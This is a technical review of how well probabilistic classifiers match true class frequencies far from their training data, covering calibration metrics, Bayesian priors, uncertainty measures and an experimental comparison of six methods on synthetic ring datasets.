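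Grefsrud and colleagues calculated five summary statistics on their test sets: the log loss, the mean KL divergence, the Wasserstein-1 distance, the ECE, and the difference between average estimated probability and accuracy. These were noisy and did not always rank the classifiers the same way. A lower log loss did not always come with a lower KL divergence, which chance in the labels can explain, since the expected values of these two measures differ only by the entropy. The researchers conclude that the log loss and the ECE can be fairly good substitutes for the KL divergence and the Wasserstein-1 distance if the test set is large enough.

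### The choice of inputs

To summarise a classifier in one number, we have to average its errors over some set of inputs. For the absolute error, the average is

∫ |f(x) − ν(x)| q(x) dx,

where q is the distribution of the inputs we choose. Usually these are test points from the same distribution as the training data.

Imagine two classifiers for dataset A. One is off by 0.01 up to r = 40 and by 0.4 beyond it, and the other is off by 0.02 everywhere. Their average absolute errors depend heavily on the inputs:

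| Inputs | Share beyond r = 40 | Accurate only up to r = 40 | Off by 0.02 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.6% | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Test points beyond r = 30 | 14% | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| Evenly spaced radii from 0 to 80 | 50% | 0.205 | 0.02 |
| Near grid (r = 80 to 120) | 100% | 0.400 | 0.02 |

(The shares assume the swapped parameters from the previous section. A version of the paper by Grefsrud and colleagues prints them in this order, which supports the swap.)

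The classifier that fails in the tail looks better on the whole test set, because so few points lie in the tail. The other measures have the same problem, although an extreme score in the tail can still strongly affect the mean KL divergence.

A plot avoids the average altogether. Grefsrud and colleagues plot the scores and ν against r, with bars that show the full spread of the scores over all directions. The bars matter because errors in different directions can cancel in the mean. They also map the difference between score and true frequency over the whole plane. A full map is impossible with many features, but we can still plot the error along a few lines or against the density of the training data.

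Another remedy is to report the tail separately. But about 86% of the points beyond r = 30 in dataset A lie between r = 30 and r = 40, so an average over the tail mostly reflects its inner edge. Splitting the tail into several rings would help, as long as the researchers also report the number of points in each.

The third option is a fixed grid, like the two used by Grefsrud and colleagues, which lets us give distant inputs as much weight as we like. We test every classifier on the same inputs, regardless of how much training data it had. But the average depends on how far the grid extends, which is arbitrary.

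In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on points in a square with sides of length 2 and tested them both there and in the surrounding region, out to a square with sides of length 10. They reported the Hellinger distance only inside the training square. Outside it, they reported the average probability of the top-ranked class, among other measures. That average shows how confident a classifier is, but not how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies.

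Rothfuss and colleagues average the Hellinger distance over ten inputs, drawn evenly between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the input distribution. Rare inputs within this range count as much as common ones, but the average excludes the tails. In dataset A, the range of radii would end before r = 30.

### The conditional kernel calibration error

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic propose the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), which depends less on how common each input is. For each score, it compares the predicted class probabilities with the class frequencies among cases that receive that score. Unlike the ECE, it does not weight the differences by the number of cases.

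In their simplest example there are only two inputs, and ν = 0.5 at both. The classifier gives one a score of 0.3 and the other a score of 0.6. The CKCE adds up the squared differences for both classes and both scores:

0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.10.

They compare it with the ECE and with an older measure, the joint kernel calibration error. In this example the joint error multiplies each difference by the share of cases with that score before squaring it:

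| Share of cases with score 0.3 | ECE | Joint kernel error | CKCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.10 |

(The ECE here adds the gaps for both classes, so it is twice as large as with one class. The paper's formula for it has the two shares the wrong way round, which the table corrects.)

When scores vary continuously, no cases share exactly the same score. The method then estimates the class frequencies at each score from cases with similar scores, using a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two scores are. This needs no bins, but the researcher still has to choose the width of the kernel and how strongly to smooth the estimate.

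To test the measure under covariate shift, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic drew a single feature x between −1 and 1 from a truncated normal distribution and moved the distribution's centre from −1 to 1 in steps. The true class frequency was always 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the score was always 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), which is much too extreme. At x = 0.5, for example, the true frequency is 0.62 and the score is 0.92. At each step they drew 1,000 labelled cases and calculated the CKCE, the ECE and the joint kernel error. The CKCE stayed constant apart from random scatter, while the other two changed clearly.

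The change in ECE here reflects a real change in the average absolute error, which we calculate to be about 0.15 when the inputs centre on 0, where score and ν agree, and about 0.26 when they centre on 0.5. A user who wants to know how large the errors are in a particular population needs this average. The CKCE is more useful for comparing two classifiers when the future population is unknown.

The experiment is also an easy case because every input has its own score. The grouping loss is therefore zero, and the class frequency at a given score can't change under covariate shift. When different inputs share a score, the CKCE can change too. For the classifier that gives everybody 0.5, the CKCE is zero at the hospital and 2 × 0.24² ≈ 0.12 at the seaside practice.

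A second test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs at different levels of brightness. One network was consistently better calibrated than another by the CKCE, but their ranking by the joint kernel error changed with brightness. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic expected the class frequencies at each score to remain stable, but this is an assumption for real photographs. If a network makes more mistakes on dark images without lowering its scores, its calibration has changed.

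Like the ECE, the CKCE measures calibration, not the distance from ν. On CIFAR-10, a model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a better CKCE than a network with an accuracy of 93.6%. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic note that one can extend the comparison to cases that share a score and another feature, such as group membership. If that feature is the whole input x, the measure compares the score with ν(x) at each input, but this again requires repeated inputs or assumptions about how ν varies.

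## What calibration can mean far from the training data

The heart disease classifier outputs a score for a 95-year-old even if the hospital has never treated anyone over 70. To decide what we can require of that score, we first consider a single input for which we can count labels, and then the case where there are no labels to count.

### Estimating one frequency from a few labels

Suppose that N patients share one input and s of them fell ill. As a prior for their true class frequency ν we take the beta distribution Beta(α, α), whose density is proportional to ν^(α − 1) (1 − ν)^(α − 1). It favours neither class, and a larger α concentrates it more tightly around 0.5. If we multiply it by the probability of the labels, ν^s (1 − ν)^(N − s), we get another beta distribution, with mean

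m = (s + α)/(N + 2α)

and variance m(1 − m)/(N + 2α + 1). The mean is the score, and the prior affects it as if we had seen α additional patients from each class. The square root of the variance is the predictive uncertainty, which the table shows after the ± sign:

| Labels seen | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0/0 (undefined) | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.50 ± 0.15 |
| One, of class 1 | 1 ± 0 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 0.55 ± 0.14 |
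| Ten, nine of class 1 | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0.83 ± 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |

The prior is uniform when α = 1 and becomes the Haldane prior when α = 0. The Haldane prior is not a proper distribution because the area under its density is infinite. As α approaches 0, half of the prior probability concentrates near 0 and half near 1. A single ill patient then rules out the half near 0, which is why the first label produces complete certainty.

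If we repeat the experiment many times with the same N and ν, s averages Nν, so the score averages (Nν + α)/(N + 2α). This differs from ν by

α(1 − 2ν)/(N + 2α),

which is zero for every ν only if α = 0. The Haldane prior is therefore the only one of these priors with an unbiased score. The others give 0.5 when there are no labels, but they pull every score towards 0.5. For ν = 0.9 and α = 1, the average score is 0.83 with ten labels and 0.899 with a thousand.

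An unbiased score can be further from ν on average than a biased one. With one label and ν = 0.9, the mean squared error is 0.090 for the unbiased score (α = 0) and 0.081 for α = 1. For ν = 0.5, the errors are 0.25 and 0.03. The unbiased score has the lower error only if ν is close to 0 or 1.

Grefsrud and colleagues recommend a larger α for anyone who wants to avoid confident errors when there is little data. But a larger α also lowers the uncertainty before any data. With α = 5 it is only half as large as with α = 1 (first row of the table), because the prior puts most of its probability near ν = 0.5.

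### Unbiased or cautious

Grefsrud and colleagues conclude that no estimate can both be unbiased for ν and approach a fixed value as the data run out. They therefore want to judge scores by calibration where training points are plentiful, and accept a bias towards 0.5 where training points are scarce.

No score can be unbiased at a single input for both ν = 0 and ν = 1 if the data set may have no labels there. If ν = 0, an unbiased score has to be 0 in every data set, because scores can't be negative and any positive score would raise the average above 0. Similarly, if ν = 1, it has to be 1 in every data set. But a data set without labels at this input is the same in both cases, so its score would have to be both 0 and 1.

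One could instead use s/N when there is at least one label and 0.5 otherwise. This score is unbiased among the data sets with at least one label, but it jumps from 0.5 to 0 or 1 with the first label. It also doesn't help in the tail, where most data sets have no label at the given input.

### From one input to a curve

When ν(x) is a curve, labels at other inputs can replace the missing ones, provided we know enough about its shape. Suppose we know that the risk of heart disease rises in a straight line with age, and the hospital has 100 patients with a mean age of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 years. A line fitted by least squares gives an unbiased estimate for every age, including 90, where there may be no patients at all. Its standard error is at most 0.05 at age 50 and 0.21 at age 90. (The fitted line can leave the range from 0 to 1, which is how it avoids the proof above.)

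So an unbiased estimate doesn't need nearby labels if an assumption connects the inputs. It still can't return to a fixed value, because it has to follow the line. The two goals still conflict, but we can now choose between them.

Assuming only that ν(x) is smooth constrains it much less. In dataset A, ν rises by up to 0.075 per unit of distance near r = 8, so any valid bound on its slope must be at least that large. Even if we knew that ν is 0.78 at r = 40, such a bound would allow every value from 0 to 1 beyond about r = 51.

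Grefsrud and colleagues treat ν(x) as an analytic function, which means that near every point it equals a power series. In theory this is a strong assumption, because the exact values of an analytic function on any short interval determine the whole curve. In practice, even a tiny error in those values can ruin the extrapolation. For example, we can blend the curve for dataset A into a constant 0.95, giving the constant the weight 1/(1 + e^(−2(r − 58))). The new curve is also analytic and differs from the old one by less than one ten-millionth up to r = 50, but at r = 63 it is 0.95 instead of 0.50. Only about two of the 10,000 training points lie where the difference is noticeable.

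### Where the distribution leaves the frequency open

Outside the support, unlimited training data would not help either. Formally, the conditional probability P(Y = 1 | X = x) is any function ν for which

P(Y = 1 and X in R) = ∫_R ν(x)p(x) dx

holds for every region R of inputs. Where p(x) = 0, the values of ν contribute nothing to the integral, so we can change them as we like. Mathematicians say that ν is unique only up to sets of probability zero.

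This also makes the covariate shift assumption empty for the 95-year-olds, because the hospital's distribution has no definite frequency of heart disease at age 95 that the practice could share. The practice's 95-year-olds still develop heart disease at some frequency, but the hospital can learn it only by assuming something about how the risk depends on age. For some inputs, such as a systolic blood pressure of 900, no such frequency exists because no patient has them.

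With synthetic data, a formula can hide the fact that the true class frequencies far from the training data are stipulated by whoever wrote the generator. The gamma densities of dataset A are positive at every distance, so Bayes' rule gives a frequency at r = 100 or r = 1,000, even though a training set of 10,000 points contains on average only 0.4 points beyond r = 63, where the majority class reverses. Suppose another researcher runs the same program but discards any point beyond r = 80. About 99 times out of 100, she gets exactly the same training set, but she has no true frequency at r = 100 and could continue the curve in any way she liked.

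Knowing the form of ν(x) may not be enough either. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, describe a logistic model with log-odds β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ in which x₂ equals 0.5 for every training case. For example, x₂ could be the number of tablets of a drug that a patient takes each day, with all the hospital's patients taking half a tablet. The data determine β₁ and the sum β₀ + 0.5β₂, but not β₀ and β₂ separately. (The paper gives the sum as β₀ + β₂, which would be right if x₂ were always 1.) If the sum is 0, the pairs (0, 0), (−1, 2) and (1, −2) for β₀ and β₂ fit any number of training cases equally well. For a new patient with x₁ = 0 who takes 2.5 tablets a day, these pairs give scores of 0.5, 0.98 and 0.02.

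### Matching the true frequency anyway

We could still insist that a score match ν(x) at such inputs, because the consequences of a decision depend on ν(x), not on how hard it was to estimate. If 60% of the practice's 95-year-olds develop heart disease, a score of 0.2 will mislead their doctor even if it was a reasonable guess. Also, as we saw earlier, only scores that match ν(x) stay calibrated under every shift.

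However, a test by this standard can reward luck. For the two ring data sets, one simple rule continues the rising trend in the bulk of the data and gives all distant points a score of 1. Another gives them all 0.5. On the near grid (r = 80 to 120), we calculate these average absolute errors:

| Score for every input | Dataset A | Dataset B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
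| 1 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

A researcher who had generated only dataset B would conclude that the second rule extrapolates almost perfectly. Over both datasets, the rules are practically tied, but the more cautious score of 0.5 has a lower average squared error (0.21) than the score of 1 (0.43). The result thus depends on which generators the researcher chose and how she measures the error.

### Returning to the prior

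In the tails, Grefsrud and colleagues instead want the score, ideally, to approach 0.5 and the reported uncertainty to be high. They compare that uncertainty with 0.29, the standard deviation of the uniform prior.

Scoring 0.5 far from the training data protects the user from serious mistakes. A score of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 whichever class occurs, while a score of 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6 when it is wrong. If the true class frequency ν(x) could be anything, 0.5 also has the smallest worst-case error. A doctor can learn from a large reported uncertainty that the training data included no similar patients.

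But 0.5 is not a neutral answer. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to act on any score above 0.1, so a score of 0.5 triggers an alarm for every unfamiliar patient. The value also depends on how we divide the classes. If we split heart disease into mild and severe and give all three classes the same probability, the probability of heart disease becomes 2/3. The hospital also knows that 31% of its patients fell ill. For a 95-year-old, it could reasonably start from that figure, or from a higher one because of the patient's age.

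### Following a trend

In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) argue with a thought experiment that a classifier can be right to give a confident score far from its training data. Suppose we have records of electronic components at temperatures between 10 and 120°C, and every component hotter than 100°C failed. A component at 500°C is far outside the data, but we can be fairly sure that it will fail too. A classifier that returned to 0.5 here would give too low a probability of failure.

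The example is convincing partly because we know what heat does to electronics. Heiss and colleagues also consider a data set where we know only that class A becomes more common in one direction. They recommend intermediate uncertainty about ν for an input far out in that direction, and more for an input equally far away at right angles to it. The uncertainty is intermediate in the first case because trends often continue but not always; in dataset A, following the trend would be a mistake.

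Their method, also called JUCAL, can produce such intermediate scores. It starts from an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose average score is the prediction. JUCAL divides all the log-odds by a number c₁ and multiplies each network's distance from the average log-odds by a number c₂. For example, two networks might have log-odds of x and 0.5x along the trend. Without the adjustment, both scores approach 1 as x grows. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the log-odds become 1.5x and 0, so the average score approaches 0.75. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4, they become 1.75x and −0.25x, and the average approaches 0.5.

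A single number therefore determines whether the ensemble is certain or undecided far from the training data. JUCAL sets c₁ and c₂ by minimising the log loss on a separate set of labelled cases. If those cases come from the same population as the training data, they include almost no distant inputs, so we can't use them to tell which of the three limits is right.

### A prior that depends on the new input

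Slavutsky and Blei point out that distance from the training data poorly predicts how much a classifier's performance will drop. A logistic regression trained only on points near the boundary between the classes can classify distant inputs well, while one trained only on points at the extremes may fail on inputs in the middle.

Their own proposal is a prior for the model's parameters that depends on the training inputs and on the new input x*. With two classes, the weight of each parameter setting is proportional to the product of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over all these inputs, where f(x) is the score under that setting. Since f(x)(1 − f(x)) is the probability of seeing one label of class 1 and one of class 0, the prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary ill patient and one imaginary healthy patient at every input, including x*.

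Suppose that only the scores 0.5 and 0.98 are possible for the patient with 2.5 tablets, and that they are otherwise equally plausible. A fixed prior gives an average score of 0.74. The factor for the new input is 0.25 for the setting that gives 0.5 and 0.018 for the one that gives 0.98, which lowers the average to 0.53. This makes the label harder to predict, as intended, but it also reduces the standard deviation of ν(x*) from 0.24 to 0.12. The model is therefore more certain about the true frequency, which is the same side effect that a large α had.

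Slavutsky and Blei argue that a new input, even without its label, is a sign that the coefficients could differ from what the training data suggest. This is hard to justify under covariate shift, because the arrival of a patient who takes 2.5 tablets isn't evidence of how often such patients fall ill. The prior makes more sense as a way to build caution into the scores than as a description of anyone's beliefs. Taken literally, the imaginary patients would also distort scores where data are plentiful, pulling a frequency of 0.9 down to about 0.63. In the experiments, the term that contains the prior has a weight of only 0.001 to 0.01, so this effect is small.

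In one experiment, the frequency of class 1 rises smoothly with a single feature. The training data omit the middle of the feature's range, where the frequency rises from 0.12 to 0.88, and about 26% of the test inputs lie in this gap. The method had a calibration error of 0.011 over all test inputs, compared with 0.018 to 0.099 for three distance-based methods. This is encouraging, but class frequencies are easier to estimate in a gap with data on both sides than at ages above 70, which have data on only one side.

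To prepare for shifts, the method also trains on small random subsamples of the training data. Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough subsamples, at least one will probably resemble the new population. The proof assumes that the new population has no inputs outside the training support, though an extension allows a small share of them. With ten bins and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof requires more than 10²² subsamples, while the experiments used 10 to 30.

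### Calibration across many problems

A Bayesian can give calibration another meaning, which applies even where there are no data. It refers to a large collection of problems whose frequencies follow the prior, rather than to one problem with a fixed ν. In each problem, we see some labels, calculate the posterior mean, and use it as the score for the next case. Since the posterior mean is the probability that the next label is 1, that label is 1 in a fraction p of the problems where the score is p.

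With the uniform prior and one label per problem, high values of ν are overrepresented among the problems in which this label is 1, and the next label is 1 in two thirds of them. The score for α = 1 is 0.67, so it is perfectly calibrated over the collection. The unbiased score is 1, which is too high by 0.33. When Grefsrud and colleagues write that a score with α > 0 is never perfectly calibrated, they mean that it doesn't average to ν over repeated data sets from one fixed problem.

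In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Philip Dawid (1982) showed that a forecaster with coherent beliefs must expect her own forecasts to be calibrated in the long run, even if her prior describes the world badly. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Donald Rubin (1984) argued that Bayesians should also use frequency calculations to keep their models tied to the real world.

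If datasets A and B are equally likely, class 1 has an average frequency of 0.53 on the near grid. A score of 0.5 is then almost calibrated across the two problems, while a score of 1 is too high by 0.47. This is little help to a user with dataset A, where a score of 0.5 is still off by 0.43 on average.

The greater difficulty is finding the right collection of problems. Heiss and colleagues note that Bayesian predictions would be calibrated if the true prior were known, but that it is often unknown or misspecified. Suppose the frequencies follow Beta(0.1, 0.1), so that most are close to 0 or 1. After one label of class 1, the next label is 1 with frequency 0.92, while the uniform prior gives 0.67. After 90 labels of class 1 out of 100, the two priors give 0.90 and 0.89, so the wrong prior hardly matters, but far from the training data there are no labels to correct it.

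Researchers can partly test a prior on real problems. For example, they could collect many data sets, hide the outermost points of each, and check how often trends continue into the hidden part. They could then estimate how much confidence is justified, on average, for a distant input along a trend, provided that the next problem resembles the ones they collected.

### Reporting a separate uncertainty

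To show why a score alone is not enough, Heiss and colleagues imagine consulting several doctors. The average probability is 0.5 whether all the doctors say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis or they give contradictory diagnoses with great confidence.

One common measure of the difference uses the entropy from the log loss. We calculate the entropy of the average score and subtract the average entropy of the individual opinions about ν(x). The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which tells us how much easier the label would be to predict if we knew the right parameters:

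| Opinions about ν(x) | Entropy of the average score | Average entropy of the opinions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row has the highest value, although an even spread seems to express more ignorance about ν(x). Heiss and colleagues suggest treating every value above the even spread's simply as high. Separate measures help in deciding what to do next, because more labelled patients reduce the uncertainty about ν(x), while extra features such as the coronary scan can make the label itself more predictable.

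Computing mutual information requires a prior and a posterior, but Jain and Bates (2025) show in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* how to approximate it without either. They train many models on randomly reweighted copies of the data and measure how much the models disagree. If the model has the right form, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian value approaches 1 as the data grow. An ordinary ensemble trains every network on the same data and varies only the random choices made in training, so it captures only the disagreement due to those choices. In their experiments, these choices accounted for the larger part of the disagreement.

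The guarantee is for large data sets, but here we need it where labels are scarce. In the earlier example, one input has a single label of class 1, and a model can estimate ν freely at that input. Reweighting the data doesn't change the label, so all the models give a score of 1 and their disagreement is zero. With several labels, the random weights that Jain and Bates use in their experiments reproduce exactly the posterior of the Haldane prior, even though the method seems to need no prior. Under the Haldane prior, a single observation is enough to produce certainty.

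A reported uncertainty also has no true value to compare it with at a single input. A score of 0.7 can be compared with ν(x), but an uncertainty of 0.29 describes what the data and the prior leave undetermined. We can check whether 90% intervals contain ν(x) 90% of the time, but at an input without data this again requires a collection of problems.

Uncertainty about ν(x) doesn't always change the decision either. If a doctor must decide immediately whether to treat a patient, the best choice depends only on the score. The uncertainty matters when she can wait, collect data or refer the patient. If ν(x) is known to be 0.5, a colleague with the same information can't predict the outcome any better. But if the patient is 95, a colleague who has treated many people of that age can probably make a better prediction.

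A classifier could make such referrals by refusing to give a score. We can't tell from calibration alone whether it refuses too often, because a classifier that refuses to score every patient over 70 has no calibration error among them. To compare it with a classifier that always answers, we have to set a penalty for each refusal. If the penalty is low, refusing is better even for the component at 500°C, but if it is high, a rough guess for the 95-year-old is better than none.

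## How tested classifiers compare with the true frequency

Grefsrud and colleagues compared six classifiers with the true class frequency ν(x) on the two ring data sets. Each classifier reports an uncertainty with its score, so the test shows how far the score is from ν(x) and whether the uncertainty is high when the score is far off.

### The six classifiers

Four of the methods use neural networks that pass a point's two coordinates through three layers of 200 neurons each.

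A neural network ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation of those scores.

An ensemble with conflictual loss works the same way, except that training biases each network slightly toward one of the classes. Where labels are plentiful, they should override this bias. Elsewhere the networks' predictions should differ, which would raise the uncertainty.

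Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and ignores a random 30% of its neurons in each calculation. Repeated predictions for the same point therefore differ. Their mean is the score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

In evidential deep learning, a single network outputs evidence for each class, which is treated as the number of labels seen. Combined with a uniform prior, these counts give a beta distribution for ν(x). A penalty during training favours the uniform distribution where the network has no evidence.

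The other two methods do not use neural networks. A Gaussian process models the log-odds as an unknown smooth surface. The estimated log-odds start around 0 everywhere, and each label changes the estimate at nearby points.

A Dirichlet process mixture describes the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own class frequency, and does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It is the only one of the six classifiers that models where the points lie as well as their classes.

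### Training and test points

Grefsrud and colleagues trained every method on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 points. They trained each network method 20 times and kept the run with the lowest log loss on the validation points. This favours runs that score well where data are dense and does not account for how the networks behave away from those regions.

The comparison covers four regions: the dense region, the tail (beyond r = 30 in dataset A and r = 20 in dataset B), the near grid (r = 80 to 120) and the far grid (r = 700 to 1,000). We expect about 11 tail points in A and 14 in B in the smallest training sets, and about 420 and 550 in the largest, based on the formulas for the rings.

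### From the dense region to the tail

In the dense region, the scores of all six methods are reasonably close to ν(x). As the training set grows, they get closer and vary less between directions.

Grefsrud and colleagues cite work from 2017 that found neural networks were not well calibrated, and work from 2005 and 2021 that found they were. Their own result supports the 2005 and 2021 findings, but only for small networks selected for low log loss and stopped before they could overfit.

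The remaining errors have different shapes because each method approximates the rings differently. On a map of the plane, the ordinary networks produce regions with straight edges, and dropout blurs those edges. The mixture produces a grid because its clouds line up with the axes, and the Gaussian process produces smooth, rounded patterns.

In the tail, a method matches ν(x) only if the true curve happens to continue the way the method extrapolates. In dataset B, the frequency of class 1 keeps rising, and the networks' scores match it almost perfectly. In dataset A, the frequency peaks at 0.81 and then falls, so the networks' scores are first too low and then, further out, too high. The Gaussian process and the mixture give scores that are too low in both tails because they return towards 0.5.

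Some of these errors show up in a reliability diagram. In dataset A, the networks are overconfident in the bins with scores close to 1, which contain many tail points, while in dataset B the same bins look well calibrated.

### On the two grids

Far from the training data, the methods split into two groups:

| | Score, dataset A | Uncertainty, dataset A | Score, dataset B | Uncertainty, dataset B |
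|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ensembles and dropout | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | around 0.9, very noisy | rises with more data on the near grid, about 0 on the far grid | about 1 | about 0 |
| Gaussian process | about 0.5 | high | about 0.5 | high |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 0.5, drifting towards 1 with more data | high | 0.5, drifting towards 1 with more data | high |
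| True class frequency | 0.07 on average (near), 0 (far) | – | above 0.99 (near), 1 (far) | – |

We calculated the last row ourselves. The scores are for class 1, our name for the class that dominates the tails of the training data. The results confirm this, because the networks' scores rise towards 1 in the tail of dataset B. The true curve matches them there, so it must also be for class 1.

A score near 1 is therefore almost exactly right in dataset B and almost as wrong as possible in dataset A. Someone who always picks the networks' highest-scoring class would be right more than 99% of the time on dataset B's near grid, but only 7% of the time on dataset A's. The reported uncertainty is usually about 0 in both cases, so it doesn't help a user tell them apart.

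The Gaussian process's scores are far from ν(x) in both data sets, since a score of 0.5 differs from ν(x) by more than 0.4 on average on either grid. But its uncertainty is high, so the user has reason not to rely on the score.

When a network's score is close to 1, its uncertainty has to be small. A distribution between 0 and 1 with mean m can't have a standard deviation above √(m(1 − m)), which is about 0.03 for m = 0.999. A better way of calculating the spread would not raise this limit, because the limit depends only on the score. Grefsrud and colleagues find that the uncertainties of all six methods are roughly proportional to √(m(1 − m)), so they add little information to the score. The factor of proportionality differs between methods, so an uncertainty of 0.1 from one method does not mean the same as 0.1 from another.

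### Why the networks become certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf explained the extreme scores in 2019. The main networks in the study use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights, applies this function and passes on the result. If we move away from the centre in a fixed direction, each neuron eventually either stays at zero or grows in a straight line. Beyond some distance, the log-odds of the whole network are then a straight line too:

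log-odds = a + b × distance.

The score approaches 1 if b is positive and 0 if b is negative. It can level off at a value in between only if b is exactly zero.

To see how this happens in dataset A, consider a tiny network with two neurons that receives the radius r directly. We choose its weights by hand:

log-odds = −4.4 + 0.4 × max(0, r) − 0.34 × max(0, r − 12).

The slope is 0.4 up to r = 12 and 0.06 beyond it. We can compare the score with the true curve:

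| r | Score | ν_A(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.04 |

Up to r = 30, where 96% of the data lie, the score stays within 0.06 of the true frequency. The second slope is positive because class 1 becomes more common between r = 12 and r = 30. With the same slope, the score then rises to 1 at distances where the true frequency has fallen to almost 0. A flatter slope would still take the score to 1, but at a greater distance.

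Ordinary recalibration does not solve the problem either, as Dey and colleagues point out. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all log-odds by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the score at r = 100 from 0.997 to 0.94, but the score still approaches 1 as r increases.

Averaging several networks helps only if their slopes have different signs. Suppose that the slope in some direction is positive for 15 of 20 networks and negative for the other five. Far out in that direction, the average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.43. If all 20 slopes are positive, the average score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0. On dataset A with 5,000 training points, the ordinary ensemble's uncertainties were noisy but well above zero, because its networks diverged. Grefsrud and colleagues regard this as unusual for a well-trained ensemble. Networks trained on the same labels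 at the edge of the data will often extrapolate in the same direction.

In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) credit David MacKay with showing in 1992, long before these methods existed, that ordinary neural networks are overconfident away from their training data.

### How the Gaussian process and the mixture extrapolate

In the Gaussian process, the correlation between the log-odds at two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)). Fitting the length ℓ to the training data gave 7.2 for dataset A with 10,000 points. With this length, the correlation is 0.38 at a distance of 10 and 0.0002 at 30. Since there are almost no training points beyond r = 50, the labels have practically no influence on the near grid. The log-odds there follow the prior, which is symmetric around 0, so the score is 0.5.

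The uncertainty on the grids also comes from the prior, but the program fits the prior's spread to the training data. In dataset A, this spread shrinks as the training set grows from 250 to 10,000 points. From the fitted values, we calculate that the uncertainty far from the training data falls from about 0.3 to about 0.2, although hardly any of the new points lie near the grids. This happens because the Gaussian process assumes that the log-odds vary as much far from the training points as among them, so a lower estimate of that variation reduces the uncertainty everywhere.

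The mixture's drift is harder to explain. It has a uniform prior for the class frequency in each cloud, so its score should be 0.5 where there are no data. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect numerical errors, since the mixture computes with very small densities there. They also mention that class 1 is more common in the tails.

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose that a narrow cloud in the middle has a standard deviation of 8 and a wide cloud that covers the tail has a standard deviation of 20. At r = 100, the density of the wide cloud is more than 10²⁷ times as high, so it alone determines the score. If 80% of its points belong to class 1, the score is 0.8. Clouds that contain no training points should pull the average back to 0.5, but they didn't pull it far enough. Changing the strength of the prior didn't remove the drift, and the sampling procedure passed the usual checks. The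 drift happens to move the score closer to the true frequency in dataset B and further from it in dataset A.

### More data and less uncertainty

One would expect more training data to reduce uncertainty. On the rings, the average uncertainty over the ordinary test set fell or stayed constant for five of the six methods as the training set grew. Only evidential deep learning became more uncertain, and Grefsrud and colleagues conclude that its uncertainties are hard to interpret. Fellaji and colleagues, who proposed the conflictual loss in 2024, had earlier found that uncertainty often did not fall with more data for ensembles, dropout and evidential deep learning.

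On the grids, more data should make little difference, because even the largest training set has no points near them. The uncertainty of the ensembles and of dropout stayed at about 0, except for the one ensemble that diverged. The mixture's uncertainty fell in dataset B and rose in dataset A.

### Other network settings

To check whether the extreme scores were due to an unlucky choice of settings, Grefsrud and colleagues repeated the test with three learning rates, three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three network sizes, ranging from one layer of 20 neurons to eight layers of 2,000. For three of the methods, they also varied a method-specific setting, such as the share of neurons that dropout turns off.

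Some combinations produced moderate scores and high uncertainties on the far grid, but most of these networks had lower accuracy and a larger Wasserstein distance on ordinary points. A network that has learned little has no strong trend to extrapolate, so its moderate scores and high uncertainties are of little use. Most of the networks that had learned the data well gave extreme scores on the far grid.

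Replacing ReLU with tanh made more of a difference. A tanh neuron's output levels off and stays between −1 and 1 instead of growing without limit, so the log-odds stay bounded and the score approaches a constant in each direction. In the experiment, that constant averaged around 0.8. On the far grid, a score of 0.8 gives an error of 0.2 in dataset B and 0.8 in dataset A, compared with errors of 0 and 1 for the ReLU networks.

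The uncertainties also changed, but inconsistently. In dataset B, both ensembles became clearly more uncertain with distance once there were at least 1,000 training points. In dataset A, only evidential deep learning became more uncertain, and its values varied greatly with direction. On the near grid, the uncertainties remained well below those of the Gaussian process and the mixture.

### Two identical classes

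In another test, Grefsrud and colleagues drew both classes from the same distribution, so the true class frequency was 0.5 at every distance. Here a score of 0.5 is right by any standard, and the methods differ mainly in their uncertainty.

The far scores of both ensembles and dropout varied greatly with the settings and the direction. We would expect this from the straight lines described above. The labels contain no trend, so chance determines whether the slope in a given direction is positive or negative, and either way the score moves away from 0.5.

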